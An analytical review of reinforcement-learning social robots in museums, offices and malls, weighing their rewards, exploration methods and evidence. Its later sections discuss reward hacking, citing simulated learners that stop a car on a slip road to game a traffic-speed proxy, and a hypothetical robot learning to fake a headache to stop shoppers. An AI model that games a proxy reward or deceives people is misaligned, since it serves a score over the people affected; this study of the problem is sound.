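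During the learning study, the software recorded an engagement score about once a second, averaged the scores over each action, and classed the average as low (up to ⅓), medium (up to ⅔) or high. It then drew a random reward from that third of the scale. The average reward was therefore about 0.17 for low engagement, 0.5 for medium and 0.83 for high. A group that scored 0.34 produced the same average reward as one that scored 0.66.

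### Favouring what it had seldom tried

Lindsey learned with a version of upper confidence bound value iteration, or UCBVI. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) developed the algorithm in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, basing it on a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The algorithm rates a rarely tried action about as high as the data allow. Trying the action then either confirms that rating or corrects it.

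Before each tour, the software recalculated its policy from the record of all earlier ones. For each action in each state, it counted how often every possible next state had followed, and treated these frequencies as probabilities. It then worked backwards from the end of the tour, using

Q(s,a) = r(s) + b + Σ p(s′) V(s′)

Here r(s) is the reward for the present state, p(s′) is the estimated probability that s′ comes next, V(s′) is the estimated value of s′, and b is a bonus for actions that the robot has seldom tried:

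b = √(1/N) + (H − h)/(20N)

N is the number of times the robot has taken that action in that state at that point in a tour, and H − h is the number of decisions left. With five decisions left, the bonus is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 after one try and 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21 after 25 tries.

Suppose the robot has gone to exhibit 2 from its present state 25 times. Visitors showed medium engagement 15 times, showed high engagement five times and left five times. If the rest of the tour is worth 3.0 after medium engagement, 3.5 after high engagement and nothing after visitors leave, its expected value is 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2.5. Adding the current reward of 0.5 and the bonus of 0.21 gives a total of 3.21.

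Exhibit 5 has a lower estimate, 2.4 before the bonus, but the robot has tried it only once. The bonus raises its total to 3.65, so the robot goes there. If the estimate stays at 2.4, the shrinking bonus brings the total down to 3.23 after the second try and 3.06 after the third, and the robot returns to exhibit 2. An ε-greedy learner would keep sending a fixed share of its visitors to exhibit 5, even after many poor results.

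Del Duchetto and Hanheide started the record with thousands of scripted tours, so the scripted choices had small bonuses from the first day and the algorithm concentrated on new ones. Their version also favoured actions the robot had tried a few times over those it had never tried, so the robot repeated a new choice over several tours before moving on to another. They found this consistency useful.

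The original algorithm would have learned too slowly for a museum. Its simpler form uses a bonus of 7HL√(1/N), where H is the most a tour can earn, N is the number of times the robot has tried an action in a given state, and L is a logarithm that grows with the size of the problem. With 33,792 states and 11 actions, L is at least 14, so the bonus exceeds H until the robot has tried the action about 9,600 times in that state. Lindsey's smaller bonus made learning practical, but Azar and colleagues proved their limit on regret for the larger one, so their proof does not cover Lindsey's version.

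The published pseudocode also differs from the masking rule described earlier. It applies the table of permitted successors when the robot picks an action, but takes the maximum over all 11 actions when it computes the value of a state. The pseudocode may abbreviate what the software did. If the software followed it exactly, the robot may have chosen worse actions, though none that the table forbade.

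### Eight weeks of learning, two weeks of script

Lindsey had given scripted tours since 2019, with a long interruption during the pandemic. In its first 103 days of recorded operation it gave more than 2,300 tours, but visitors completed only about 18 per cent of them. The low completion rate led the researchers to try having the robot learn. They found that low engagement at the first stop was associated with a 20 per cent drop in the chance that visitors would continue.

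After the eight weeks of learning, the researchers put the robot back on the script for two weeks, since people might have been staying longer only because they were glad to be in a museum again after lockdown. The average number of stops fell back to its earlier level, and the completion rate nearly did too. The 22.8 per cent increase covers the whole learning phase, including a first week in which the robot tried many new choices, so exploration evidently did not ruin the tours.

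Most visitors probably still left early. If the completion rate under the script was still 18 per cent, a 30 per cent increase would have raised it to only about 23 per cent. The paper reports no significance tests for the increases, and the comparison lasted only two weeks.

The learned policy adapted to the engagement score. In the art tour, the robot visited exhibits in different orders depending on whether engagement was low, medium or high. It gave extra descriptions most often near the start, and at later stops only when engagement was medium or high.

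By early 2022, the robot had tried about 13 per cent of the possible combinations of state and action, counting the scripted tours. It didn't need to try them all, since an algorithm can reasonably neglect actions that look poor. The robot also couldn't reach some states at will, because they arise only if visitors behave in a particular way. When Del Duchetto and Hanheide simulated five more weeks, new combinations became steadily rarer, even though the simulated visitors never left.

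Lindsey's choices at the later stops suggest that it still had a good deal to learn. An extra description always earns some reward, and at the last exhibit the robot has almost no future reward to lose if people walk away. A fully trained robot would therefore nearly always give one there, even to a bored group. Lindsey held back extra descriptions from bored groups at later stops, which was kinder to them but probably earned it less reward.

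### Masks, questions and eager visitors

Detected engagement fell during the learning phase, although people stayed longer. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that masks may have prevented the network from judging engagement accurately. The dates fit this explanation. The UK government (2022) introduced its "Plan B" restrictions on 8 December 2021 and lifted them on 27 January 2022, when masks stopped being compulsory in indoor venues. The mask rule covered about six and a half of the eight learning weeks, but not the two scripted weeks that followed. The network was trained on videos recorded in early 2019, when hardly any visitors would have worn masks.

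During learning, engagement stayed at the same level from one action to the next almost half the time, whereas under the script it was equally likely to rise, fall or stay the same. Masks may also explain this difference, if they did lower the scores, because a network that rates nearly every masked face as bored would produce steady scores.

The dates also weaken the two-week check. The researchers wanted the check to rule out explanations such as mask-wearing, but the robot returned to the script less than two weeks after the mask rule ended. The learning weeks included the Christmas holidays and a wave of infections, which may have changed who came to the museum. The Toronto study avoided this problem by running both modes on the same afternoons.

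A simpler explanation for the longer tours is that the robot stopped asking visitors whether they wanted to hear more. Under the script, visitors made this choice at each exhibit, but during learning the robot made it for them. If one group in 20 had been giving up at each of the five choices, removing them would have raised the number of completed tours by 29 per cent (1/0.95⁵ = 1.29) without any learning. A robot that chose at random from the permitted actions, also without asking, would have tested this, but the researchers, like the Toronto team, did not run one.

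The scripted tours may also have misled the robot about extra descriptions. Visitors heard these only if they asked, and people who ask to hear more are likely to stay anyway. Suppose 90 per cent stayed after 200 descriptions they had requested, but only 70 per cent after 50 that the robot gave unasked. Combined, that is 215 out of 250, or 86 per cent, so the robot would overestimate how often visitors stay after an unrequested description. Engagement is part of the state, which corrects for some of this bias but not for differences among people with the same engagement score.

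The reward favours long tours, as Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge, because every action earns something. A group that hears the introduction and then sees one exhibit with high engagement earns the robot three rewards averaging 0.83, for a total of 2.5. A group that stays for the introduction and all five exhibits with extra descriptions, at low engagement throughout, earns it 16 rewards averaging 0.17, for a total of about 2.7. Longer tours are therefore partly a result of how the researchers designed the reward, and they do not show that people enjoyed the visit more.

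### What visitors gave up

The fixed script let visitors decide whether to hear more about an exhibit, but the learning robot made that decision for them. Visitors could no longer ask to hear more about a Roman pot during the tour, and those who had heard enough had to listen, stop the tour or walk off. Restricting the robot to approved actions did not prevent this, because "describe it further" was approved whether or not anyone had asked for it. The researchers could have had the robot keep asking visitors if they wanted to hear more, and let it learn only the order of the exhibits.

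*Next-Gen Museum Guides* (2025) describes a later guide robot in a maritime museum. Its list of movements is as short as Lindsey's, but visitors make most of the choices. A language model controls the robot through a few fixed commands, such as going to a named area or ending the tour. The robot leads people to the first two areas, after which they can ask for any area they like, look around by themselves or finish. The tour also ends after two minutes without interaction.

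Del Duchetto and Hanheide measured how long people stayed and how engaged they appeared, but did not report complaints, physical contact with the robot or discomfort as outcomes. Fewer visitors stopped or abandoned their tours during learning, which is mildly reassuring, but people can follow a guide to the end while uncomfortable. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on whether exploring within the table was safer than following the script or using a less restricted robot.

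Lindsey was still working in August 2023 and had completed more than 15,000 interactions since 2018, according to the University of Lincoln's *Guiding Robot Guides* (2023). At a workshop with the county council and Arts Council England, participants wanted tours that more kinds of visitors could follow, and training for museum staff so they could help tailor them. The university also identified better speech as a priority, including vocabulary that adapts to the listener. The robot could not have learned to use simpler words from experience with its 11 actions.

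## Do approved behaviours stop a robot from bothering passers-by?

A robot can keep to a list of harmless behaviours and still annoy people, because approving a greeting doesn't determine when the robot should use it. A visitor looking for help may welcome a "hello", but one who hadn't noticed the robot may find it unpleasant. *S.E.A.G.R* (2026), a design for a robot that adapts its greetings to people's culture and emotions, notes that even a culturally correct greeting can feel inappropriate if it is too abrupt or comes from the wrong distance. Neither museum study measured whether bad timing bothered people. A study at an office entrance in Japan came closer to measuring this, because its researchers penalised the robot when people showed signs of discomfort.

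### Ten actions at an office entrance

Ozaki, Ishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Can User-Centered Reinforcement Learning Allow a Robot to Attract Passersby*, wanted a robot in a company's office to call out to people who might be interested in an exhibition of the company's technology and leave the rest alone. Visitors often sat near the entrance for tens of minutes until an employee came to meet them, and some got bored and went to look at the exhibition. Others crossed the same floor to reach the toilets.

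The robot, a palm-sized humanoid called Sota, stood on a table and chose among ten actions, none of which was likely to injure anyone. It could wait for five seconds, greet the passer-by, look at them, make a joyful movement, blink, explain how to start the exhibition's service, or say goodbye. It could also say "I'm sorry", "Excuse me" or "It's rainy today".

A depth camera tracked each passer-by's position and head direction. The software used these to put the person in one of seven classes: not found, passing by, looking at the robot, hesitating, approaching, engaged with the robot, or leaving. The classes came from an earlier study, *Decision-Making Prediction for Human-Robot Engagement between Pedestrian and Robot Receptionist* (Yamada, Ozaki and colleagues, 2018). The robot's state combined the person's current and previous classes, giving 49 states and 490 values to learn. This distinguished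 somebody who had just glanced over from somebody who had been looking for a while.

The reward rose when a person moved closer to using the service and fell when their state suggested more discomfort than before. The designers decided in advance which changes counted as discomfort, which carries its own risks. The robot learned with the standard one-step rule for options, using a large step size of 0.5.

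To explore, the robot used softmax selection, which gives every action some chance but favours those with higher estimates:

p(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/T)

The sum is over all ten actions. T, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. It started at 1 in every state and shrank by 2 per cent each time the robot updated its estimates for that state. Suppose one action has an estimate of 1 and the other nine have estimates of 0. At first the robot picks the best action only 23 per cent of the time. If the estimates stay the same, this rises to 63 per cent after 50 updates and above 99 per cent after 100. So for its first few dozen choices in each state, the robot often acts more or less at random, including towards people who only want to use the toilet. The learning lasted three days, and Ozaki and colleagues do not report how many people the robot bothered in that time.

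### Fewer unwanted greetings

The researchers then switched off learning and compared the robot's starting policy with its learned one. They recorded 209 episodes, each covering one person passing through the area. The starting policy ran for 13.7 hours over three days, and the learned policy for 26.7 hours over six.

| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot called out, person used the service | 11 | 7 |
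| Robot called out, person did not use it | 59 | 23 |
| Robot stayed silent, person used the service | 0 | 0 |
| Robot stayed silent, person did not use it | 17 | 92 |
| Total episodes | 87 | 122 |

Ozaki and colleagues counted a greeting as correct if the person then used the service, and silence as correct if the person did not. The starting policy was correct in 32 per cent of episodes (28 of 87) and the learned policy in 81 per cent (99 of 122). Under the starting policy, the robot called out to 78 per cent of the people who did not use the service (59 of 76), compared with 20 per cent (23 of 115) under the learned policy. The robot had the same ten actions throughout, so the change came entirely from when it used them.

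The learned values suggest that the robot did this by holding back until somebody showed an interest. For a person who was just passing, it now rated waiting above all nine other actions. Once the person looked at the robot, it rated one of the other actions highest. It had learned much less about what to do next. Most of the alternatives for people who were looking still had their starting value of zero, probably because the robot had never tried them.

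### Were the other greetings unwelcome?

The researchers inferred from the 2018 study that a greeting bothers people who don't go on to use the service, but they did not ask anyone in these episodes how they felt. The inference is plausible for somebody hurrying to the toilet, but some of the 59 people may have felt nothing. In the field study *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, most passers-by did not notice the robot, and more glanced over once it began to make a sound. The inference can also miss people who are startled by a greeting but still try the service.

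The zeros in the table are weak evidence, because a greeting counted as "missed" only if somebody used the service without the robot having called out to them. If a person would have enjoyed the exhibition but walked past a silent robot, the researchers counted the silence as correct. Even if everyone who used the service counted as missed, a robot that never spoke would have been right in 87 per cent of the first set of episodes and 94 per cent of the second, compared with 81 per cent for the learned policy.

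A silent robot would not serve its purpose, though, and the learned policy moved some way towards silence. The share of people who used the service fell from 13 per cent (11 of 87) to 6 per cent (7 of 122). With numbers this small, the fall could be due to chance, but the results do not support the paper's conclusion that learning can increase the chance of serving people without bothering them. The share of greetings that led to use of the service rose from 16 to 23 per cent, which could also be due to chance.

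The two policies ran on different days, so the mix of visitors may have differed. Hundreds of employees worked in the building, and those who had already tried the service had little reason to use it again. The method also treated every passer-by as if they were alone.

The starting policy was easy to beat because it called out to 80 per cent of people. A hand-written rule to greet only people who looked at the robot might have done as well as the learned policy, without three days of practice on the public. Designers who trust the result could now add that rule to the greeting's initiation set. A later robot would then have the better timing from its first day and could not lose it through exploration.

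### A safe path that made people jump

A robot's movements can also be badly timed. In *Towards a socially acceptable collision avoidance for a mobile robot*, Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues tested a wheeled humanoid, 120 centimetres tall, in the corridor of a Japanese shopping mall. With a standard collision-avoidance method, the robot used its own velocity and those of nearby pedestrians to predict collisions, and took the most efficient path that would avoid them. In two hours, 168 people came within five metres of the robot, and there were no collisions. Even so, six of them (3.6 per cent) seemed to feel unsafe and abruptly changed their speed or direction, including one who almost jumped aside.

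The robot avoided collisions, but it turned away later than people expected. In another scene, a group of pedestrians, who could not know that the robot would go round them, parted to let it through while it still had plenty of time to do so. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that public robots are often portrayed as needing no support from people nearby, but in this corridor the pedestrians did much of the avoiding.

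Shiomi and colleagues also tried a method based on how people walk. They recorded how 14 participants moved around the robot as each walked towards it nine times. They used the recordings to set up a "social force" model, in which people and robots steer as if they repelled one another, more strongly at close range. In a controlled test with 25 participants, the robot using this model began to turn after about four seconds. With the standard method, both the robot and the participant were still moving in a straight line after eight seconds. Participants found the social-force robot less obstructive, although on average it passed only 11 centimetres further away (0.87 metres instead of 0.76). The earlier turn may have mattered more than the extra space.

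In the mall, none of the 160 people who came near the social-force robot reacted abruptly. With so few encounters, the true rate of abrupt reactions could be as high as about 2 per cent, and coders had to judge from video whether people felt unsafe. The robot used the social-force model to move when people expected it to, and kept the standard method running as a backup to avoid collisions if a pedestrian did something the model didn't cover.

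### Attracting shoppers

Shop owners want robots to interrupt people, at least a little. Shi (2017), in *Social robots that naturally initiate interaction with people*, interviewed ten managers in a Japanese mall. Eight wanted to use a robot and the other two wanted to see whether it worked. When Shi asked what a robot must avoid, four said bothering visitors.

Three of the shops then tried a robot for eight hours each. At a cake shop, the robot turned towards passers-by and advertised the products, with a two-second gap between announcements after adjustments the manager requested. The share of people who stopped near the shop rose from 2.7 to 13.7 per cent, but the share who visited it rose only from 2.4 to 3.2 per cent. The manager liked the robot at weekends but was less keen on weekdays, when she felt embarrassed to be running the shop surrounded by children.

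Shi heard no complaints during the trials, and people seemed happy. He didn't interview any passers-by, because he thought interviewers near the shop might change how people behaved. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody was bothered, since complaining takes effort and someone who dislikes a robot in a corridor can keep walking.

In another of Shi's experiments, a robot offered flyers to pedestrians in two ways. In one, it stood still and held out a flyer to anyone who came within a metre. In the other, it picked a pedestrian, approached from the front and extended its arm only when close. Among people who had not just seen someone else take a flyer, 51 per cent accepted one from the stationary robot and 77 per cent from the robot that approached. Of 16 people who explained why they had accepted, six said the robot's behaviour felt natural. The only interviewee who had refused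 a flyer worked in the mall and already knew what it said.

Before setting off, the approaching robot's software estimated how much discomfort the approach would cause everyone except the target, based on how close the robot would come to them. It weighed this against the chance of handing over a flyer. The state used in the office study described only one passer-by, so it couldn't represent whether greeting that person would block someone else's path.

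The largest of these trials, reported in *Behavioral Assessment of a Humanoid Robot When Attracting Pedestrians in a Mall*, covered more than 65,000 pedestrians in Osaka. A Sota robot used one of three fixed behaviours, each on different dates. It stopped 5.7 per cent of people when it raised a hand and asked them to talk to it, 7.7 per cent when it danced and sang, and 10.6 per cent when it acted as if it had a headache and muttered that it was in trouble. Fewer people stopped around noon than at three or four in the afternoon.

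By the office study's inference, the robot would have bothered about nine in ten pedestrians even with its most effective behaviour. That seems far too many, so the inference is a crude measure of discomfort. Stopping is no better as a measure of comfort. People who stopped because the robot seemed to need help heard an advertisement for a shop. About 42 per cent of them stayed to the end, more than with the other behaviours, so they can't all have been put off, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone felt tricked. They set a stricter rule for the four human advertisers they hired for comparison, forbidding them to annoy pedestrians into stopping.

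### Talking over people

A robot can also time its speech badly after someone has chosen to stop. Koike, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives You to Interact?*, put a talking Sota robot beside the map in an Osaka mall for two days. It used prepared phrases to greet people as they came near and a language model to answer their questions. Of the 163 groups that started a conversation, 110 had at least one problem. The most common was overlapping speech or poor timing, which occurred 81 times, compared with 52 system errors and 18 wrong directions. One man asked three times where McDonald's was, but each time the robot was already talking and did not register the question. He looked frustrated and walked away.

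In 19 per cent of the 232 groups that stopped to look at the robot, people ran into a problem but then got a reasonable answer, usually by waiting for the robot to finish or by asking again. Nearly nine in ten of the problems in these groups involved timing. System errors were more common in groups that gave up and left. Poor timing was frequent but often easy to recover from, at least for people who wanted something from the robot. The researchers studied only groups that stopped, so their figures leave out anyone who changed course to avoid the robot.

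People can find a robot's bad timing funny. *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025) describes a robot that kept dancing after a man asked it to stop. It told him to say "stop dancing", and when he did, it replied that it couldn't, because it was not dancing. He and the two people with him laughed. Someone alone and in a hurry might have found the same exchange less amusing, so even an exact record of what the robot did and when may not show whether the exchange was unpleasant.

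### Waiting for a sign of interest

A robot can show passers-by that it is available without calling out to them. Kato, Kanda and Ishiguro (2015), in *May I help you?*, studied how staff in a shopping mall deal with visitors who may or may not want help. When a visitor starts to approach, staff take a few steps towards them before either has spoken. When staff can't tell what a visitor wants, they show that they are available and let the visitor make the next move. A robot that copied this behaviour in a real mall was less intrusive to pedestrians and still started interactions.

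Holding back may encourage people to act. Kawai, Fuse and colleagues (2026) found in *Enryo as Considerate Action-Refraining* that people took more initiative in a computer-based apple-catching task when they saw their artificial partner as considerately holding back. (*Enryo* is a Japanese word for this kind of restraint.) The finding is a correlation, and the task did not involve a robot in a public place, but it is consistent with what Kato and colleagues saw in the mall. It gives designers a reason to include a visible "available" behaviour on the approved list, such as turning slightly towards someone without speaking. The office robot could look at people, but its three days of learning left most such alternatives untested.

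Reading people's intentions remains difficult even at close range. Schiffmann, Struth and colleagues recorded 201 people walking up to a robot at the Deutsches Museum in Bonn for *When to Say "Hi"* (2025). The robot randomly either greeted them or let them speak first, and 59 per cent of visitors started the conversation themselves. The researchers then labelled each tenth of a second of video by whether the robot should have been waiting, speaking or listening, and trained a model to predict the correct label half a second ahead from the visitor's posture and face.

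On 22 visits it had not been trained on, the model was right 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for always choosing to wait. It did worst at recognising when to listen, because the only sign that a visitor is about to speak may be a slight movement of the mouth. It would sometimes talk over people, as the robot in Osaka did. The researchers had not yet tested it in live conversations, and had left out groups because groups are harder to predict. Everyone in the recordings had pressed a button to give consent before walking up to the robot, so the model never had to recognise a person who wanted to be left alone.

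## Can a robot learn the wrong lesson from approved behaviours?

Designers who restrict a robot to approved behaviours must still decide what to reward. The algorithm will favour whichever permitted behaviour scores best, even if the score measures the wrong thing. The office robot in Japan lost reward when people seemed uncomfortable, while Lindsey received more reward the longer a tour lasted. Each robot learned from only one reward, so neither study could show what the robot would have learned from a different one. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, tried three rewards on the same type of robot with the same six choices.

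### Six ways of speaking

The researchers placed a Sota robot beside the floor map on two floors of a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days, it had more than 1,400 encounters with visitors, who asked it for directions or just chatted. At the start of each encounter, the learning algorithm chose whether the robot would speak slowly, normally or fast, and whether it would be concise or detailed. The fast voice was twice as fast as the slow one. A language model wrote the robot's replies, and the software prompted it either to keep them short or to add examples and explanations. The researchers had already tested all six styles on the robot and agreed they were natural and safe.

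Each encounter counted as a success or a failure, by one of three measures:

- User rating: the visitor gave the conversation at least 6 out of 7 for satisfaction.
- Closure: the conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye.
- Turns: the robot greeted the visitor, the visitor spoke, the robot replied, and the visitor spoke again.

The team set a high threshold for ratings because visitors in its earlier studies had rated robots generously. For closure and turns, three of the researchers watched every encounter live on camera and voted. The team trained a separate learner on each measure. Each learner was meant to try every style five times and then choose the style itself in 450 more encounters.

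### Thompson sampling

A learning problem like this one, with several choices and no state, is called a multi-armed bandit. The learner looks for the style with the highest average success rate, regardless of who is in front of the robot. Song and colleagues used Thompson sampling, a 1933 method explained in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017).

For each style, the learner keeps a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which shows how plausible each possible success rate is. Under Beta(1, 1), every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β, and the mean is α/(α + β). In the closure condition, normal-concise speech succeeded in four of its first five trials. This turns Beta(1, 1) into Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 5/7, or 0.71. Another failure would make it Beta(5, 3), with a mean of 0.63.

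Before each encounter, the learner draws one random number from every style's curve and uses the style with the highest draw. A style with few trials has a wide curve, so its draw is sometimes high even if its mean is low. Russo and colleagues give an example with three choices, which have succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, 400 of 1,000, and two of five. Thompson sampling picks the first 82 per cent of the time and the third 18 per cent, and almost never picks the second. In a public place, fewer people would therefore encounter behaviours that trials have already shown to work badly than under ε-greedy selection.

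The robot can also give up on a good choice after early bad luck. In the closure condition, slow-detailed and fast-detailed speech each failed in their first five trials, which gave each a Beta(1, 6) distribution. The chance that a draw from this distribution exceeds 0.4, slightly more than the best styles achieved, is 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent. After three more failures, it is 1 per cent. Such a start could be due to chance. If all six styles had really succeeded 36 per cent of the time, the average in this condition, there would still have been a 49 per cent chance that at least one would fail its first five trials.

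### Three rewards, three favourites

The three learners ended up with different habits. The table gives each style's successes out of the number of times the robot used it.

| Style | User rating | Closure | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 18 of 44 | 32 of 96 | 118 of 198 |
| Slow, detailed | 19 of 39 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 8 |
| Normal, concise | 62 of 98 | 58 of 148 | 55 of 99 |
| Normal, detailed | 146 of 240 | 38 of 105 | 9 of 18 |
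| Fast, concise | 6 of 16 | 44 of 114 | 12 of 27 |
| Fast, detailed | 24 of 43 | 0 of 8 | 70 of 117 |

When user ratings were the reward, the robot used normal-detailed speech half the time, although normal-concise speech had a slightly higher success rate by the end. Rewarding closure favoured normal-concise speech, and rewarding turns favoured slow-concise speech. The largest difference was for fast-detailed speech, which succeeded in 60 per cent of encounters when measured by turns and in none when measured by closure. Song and colleagues suggest that detailed replies prolong a conversation or open new topics, which keeps it from ending cleanly.

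That explanation doesn't fit normal-detailed speech, which reached closure 36 per cent of the time, about as often as the concise styles. Some of the favourites were also barely ahead. Under closure, four styles succeeded between 33 and 39 per cent of the time, each with a standard error of four or five points, so a different style could easily have come first with different visitors.

### Different days, different visitors

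Song and colleagues also had the robot choose among the permitted styles at random, a comparison that the Toronto and Lincoln studies lacked. However, they collected most of the learners' data on weekdays and most of the random data on holidays, when the visitors were different. They concluded that a fair comparison was difficult and put the results in an appendix. The learners succeeded in 57 per cent of encounters by rating, 36 per cent by closure and 57 per cent by turns, compared with 58, 37 and 58 per cent for random choice. These figures show no benefit from learning, but holiday visitors may be easier to please, so the learners could have done better than random choice on the same days.

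A later experiment, which compared three versions of a mall robot on three weekdays, avoided this problem by switching versions at random times (Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira, 2026, *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation*).

The random run is still useful because it applied all three measures to the same 450 encounters, where they largely agreed. Fast speech earned high ratings in 73 per cent of encounters, against 51 per cent for the slower speeds. It also did better on closure (49 against 31 per cent) and turns (71 against 51 per cent). Fast-detailed speech never reached closure in its eight trials with the learner, but did so in 35 of 74 encounters in the random run. At that rate, eight failures in a row would have only a 0.6 per cent probability.

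Something besides the reward must therefore have differed between the runs, most likely the visitors. The three learners also had different visitors, because the researchers ran two conditions at a time on separate floors and started another when one finished. The study clearly shows that the three learners settled into different habits, but it is much weaker evidence that the rewards caused the differences.

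The researchers later fitted statistical models to the encounters and found that the effect of speech style also depended on whether the visitor was alone and whether bystanders were near. With slow-concise speech, the odds of a high rating from a lone visitor were about a fifth of those from a group. If half of all groups gave a high rating, for example, about 17 per cent of lone visitors would. Normal-detailed speech closed this gap. When bystanders were near, conversations in the normal-detailed and fast-concise styles became less likely to reach two turns, relative to slow-concise ones. The learners used none of this information because each looked for a single best style for everyone.

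These patterns are tentative. Ten of the 114 terms in the three models reached the usual threshold for significance, and about six would do so by chance. The two crowd effects have the strongest support. The models for ratings and turns also cover nearly 900 encounters each, about twice as many as one learner had, so they probably include the random run with its holiday visitors.

### What turns and minutes measure

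Suppose a visitor asks the robot where the toilets are, hears the right answer and leaves without replying. The encounter counts as a failure by both turns and closure. If the robot misunderstands and the visitor has to ask again, the encounter counts as a success by turns because the conversation has more of them.

Such cases are probably common. In their earlier study of a similar robot, Koike and colleagues found that people who wanted directions talked very little and most often repeated themselves when something went wrong. Others asked for directions only to test the robot, then typically walked off the opposite way. A second turn can therefore come from interest, confusion or play. None of the three rewards in the later study depended on whether anyone reached the right shop, so a visitor given wrong directions could still thank the robot and rate it 7 out of 7.

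The time people spend with a robot is just as ambiguous. Akalin and Loutfi describe a mall robot whose reward took engagement into account. People spent more time with it when it could make small talk, which might be pleasant if they had an hour to spare but not if they were looking for a pharmacy.

Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Robots Intervene?*, asked 32 volunteers to collect supplies for a patient in a simulated hospital, with help from a robot. A persistent version of the robot followed them around and often offered help, while a selective version stepped in only when asked or when the situation suggested a need. Volunteers rated the persistent version as more intrusive, at 2.88 out of 5 compared with 1.91. With the selective version, volunteers whose sessions ran longer tended to enjoy them less and to rate the robot as less intelligent. People who were struggling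 may have taken longer, but a learning robot rewarded for longer sessions would still have favoured whatever produced them.

Measuring how long conversations last or how often visitors speak can also miss an improvement. In *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots*, Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) cut a mall robot's average response delay from 2.14 to 1.15 seconds. Ratings of how smoothly the conversation went rose from 4.7 to 6.1 out of 7, but conversations lengthened only from 54 to 56 seconds, and the number of times visitors spoke rose only from 5.7 to 6.0. A reward based on either measure would have barely favoured the faster robot. The ratings came from only 15 people per version, and each version ran on a different day.

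Developers of other conversational systems have the same problem. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), which treats a return within six hours as a sign of engagement, acknowledges that some people return because the assistant was useful and others because it wasn't. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026), on a home robot for autistic children, warns that judging therapeutic value by engagement makes it easy to overestimate the benefit.

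Turns and time still have some value as measures. A robot that nobody answers is no use as a guide, and in the random run the styles that held people's attention also earned good ratings. But a measure that usually matches what designers want may stop matching it once a learner starts to maximise it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained simulated learners on such proxy measures. One learner controlled a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic, although the real aim was short journeys. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road, which kept everyone else moving fast and left its passengers stuck. The larger networks got the wrong result by using an acceptable behaviour, braking, at the wrong time.

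### How far a bad reward can lead

A defender of restricted sets can reply that a bad reward does little damage if the robot has few ways to pursue it. With six speaking styles, the worst result is that the robot always uses the worst one. In the random run, the share of high ratings ranged from 40 per cent for slow-detailed speech to 74 per cent for fast-concise speech, so choosing by the wrong measure could have lowered that share by at most about 33 points.

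The actual loss in ratings was probably smaller. We can estimate it by assuming that each style would have earned the same ratings in all three conditions as it did in the ratings condition. Given how often each learner used each style, the one rewarded for turns would then have earned high ratings in about 50 per cent of encounters and the one rewarded for closure in 52 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the one rewarded for ratings. These figures are rough because the visitors differed, but they suggest a modest loss of five to seven points.

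The mathematics partly supports this reply. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if it ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round. In the paper's example, a robot can clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because any choice of rooms that scores higher on this proxy is at least as good overall. Rewarding it only for the attic isn't safe, because cleaning the attic alone would then score higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

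When a robot may use every possible policy, including random mixtures of actions, a safe proxy (one that is never misleading) must provably either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. For a finite set of policies, some other safe proxy almost always exists. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail in the conditions for this.) This doesn't guarantee that the designers' chosen proxy is safe.

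A robot with a short list of behaviours can still have infinitely many policies if it may mix them. Suppose three styles have true values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the proxy gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The order is the same, so the proxy is safe if the robot must always use one style. If it may mix them, it could use the best style 70 per cent of the time and the worst 30 per cent, for an average of 0.66 by both measures. This mixture is truly better than always using the middle style (0.66 against 0.5), but the proxy ranks it lower (0.66 against 0.8). The error matters little for a learner that eventually settles on the style with the highest proxy score, because here that style also has the highest true value.

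The number of decisions the robot makes matters more. In a traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues found that giving the learner finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. This favours coarse, restricted choices, but having few actions did not prevent the problem in another of their simulations, where the learner could only raise, lower or keep the current level of pandemic restrictions. When its reward left out the political cost, larger networks imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection, and the true reward dropped sharply.

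A learner that picks one of six styles regardless of the situation has six possible policies. The museum's greeting robot, which chooses one of five behaviours in each of 12 situations, has 5¹², or about 244 million. The reply is therefore convincing for the mall robot but much weaker for a guide like Lindsey, which could lengthen its tours through a series of permitted choices.

Restricting a robot to approved behaviours assumes that even the worst of them is tolerable when the robot uses it all the time. In the Osaka trial with 65,000 pedestrians, the robot had three fixed behaviours, and the one that stopped the most people was pretending to be in trouble by faking a headache. If a robot could choose among the three and earned a point for each person who stopped, it would learn to fake the headache constantly.

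### The style and the words

The limit of 33 points applies only to the differences between styles. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family wrote the mall robot's replies, and the six choices did not determine what the robot said. The speech software enforced the speed, but "concise" was only an instruction that the language model might not follow. The pilot could show that a fast voice was harmless, but it couldn't test every reply the robot might give.

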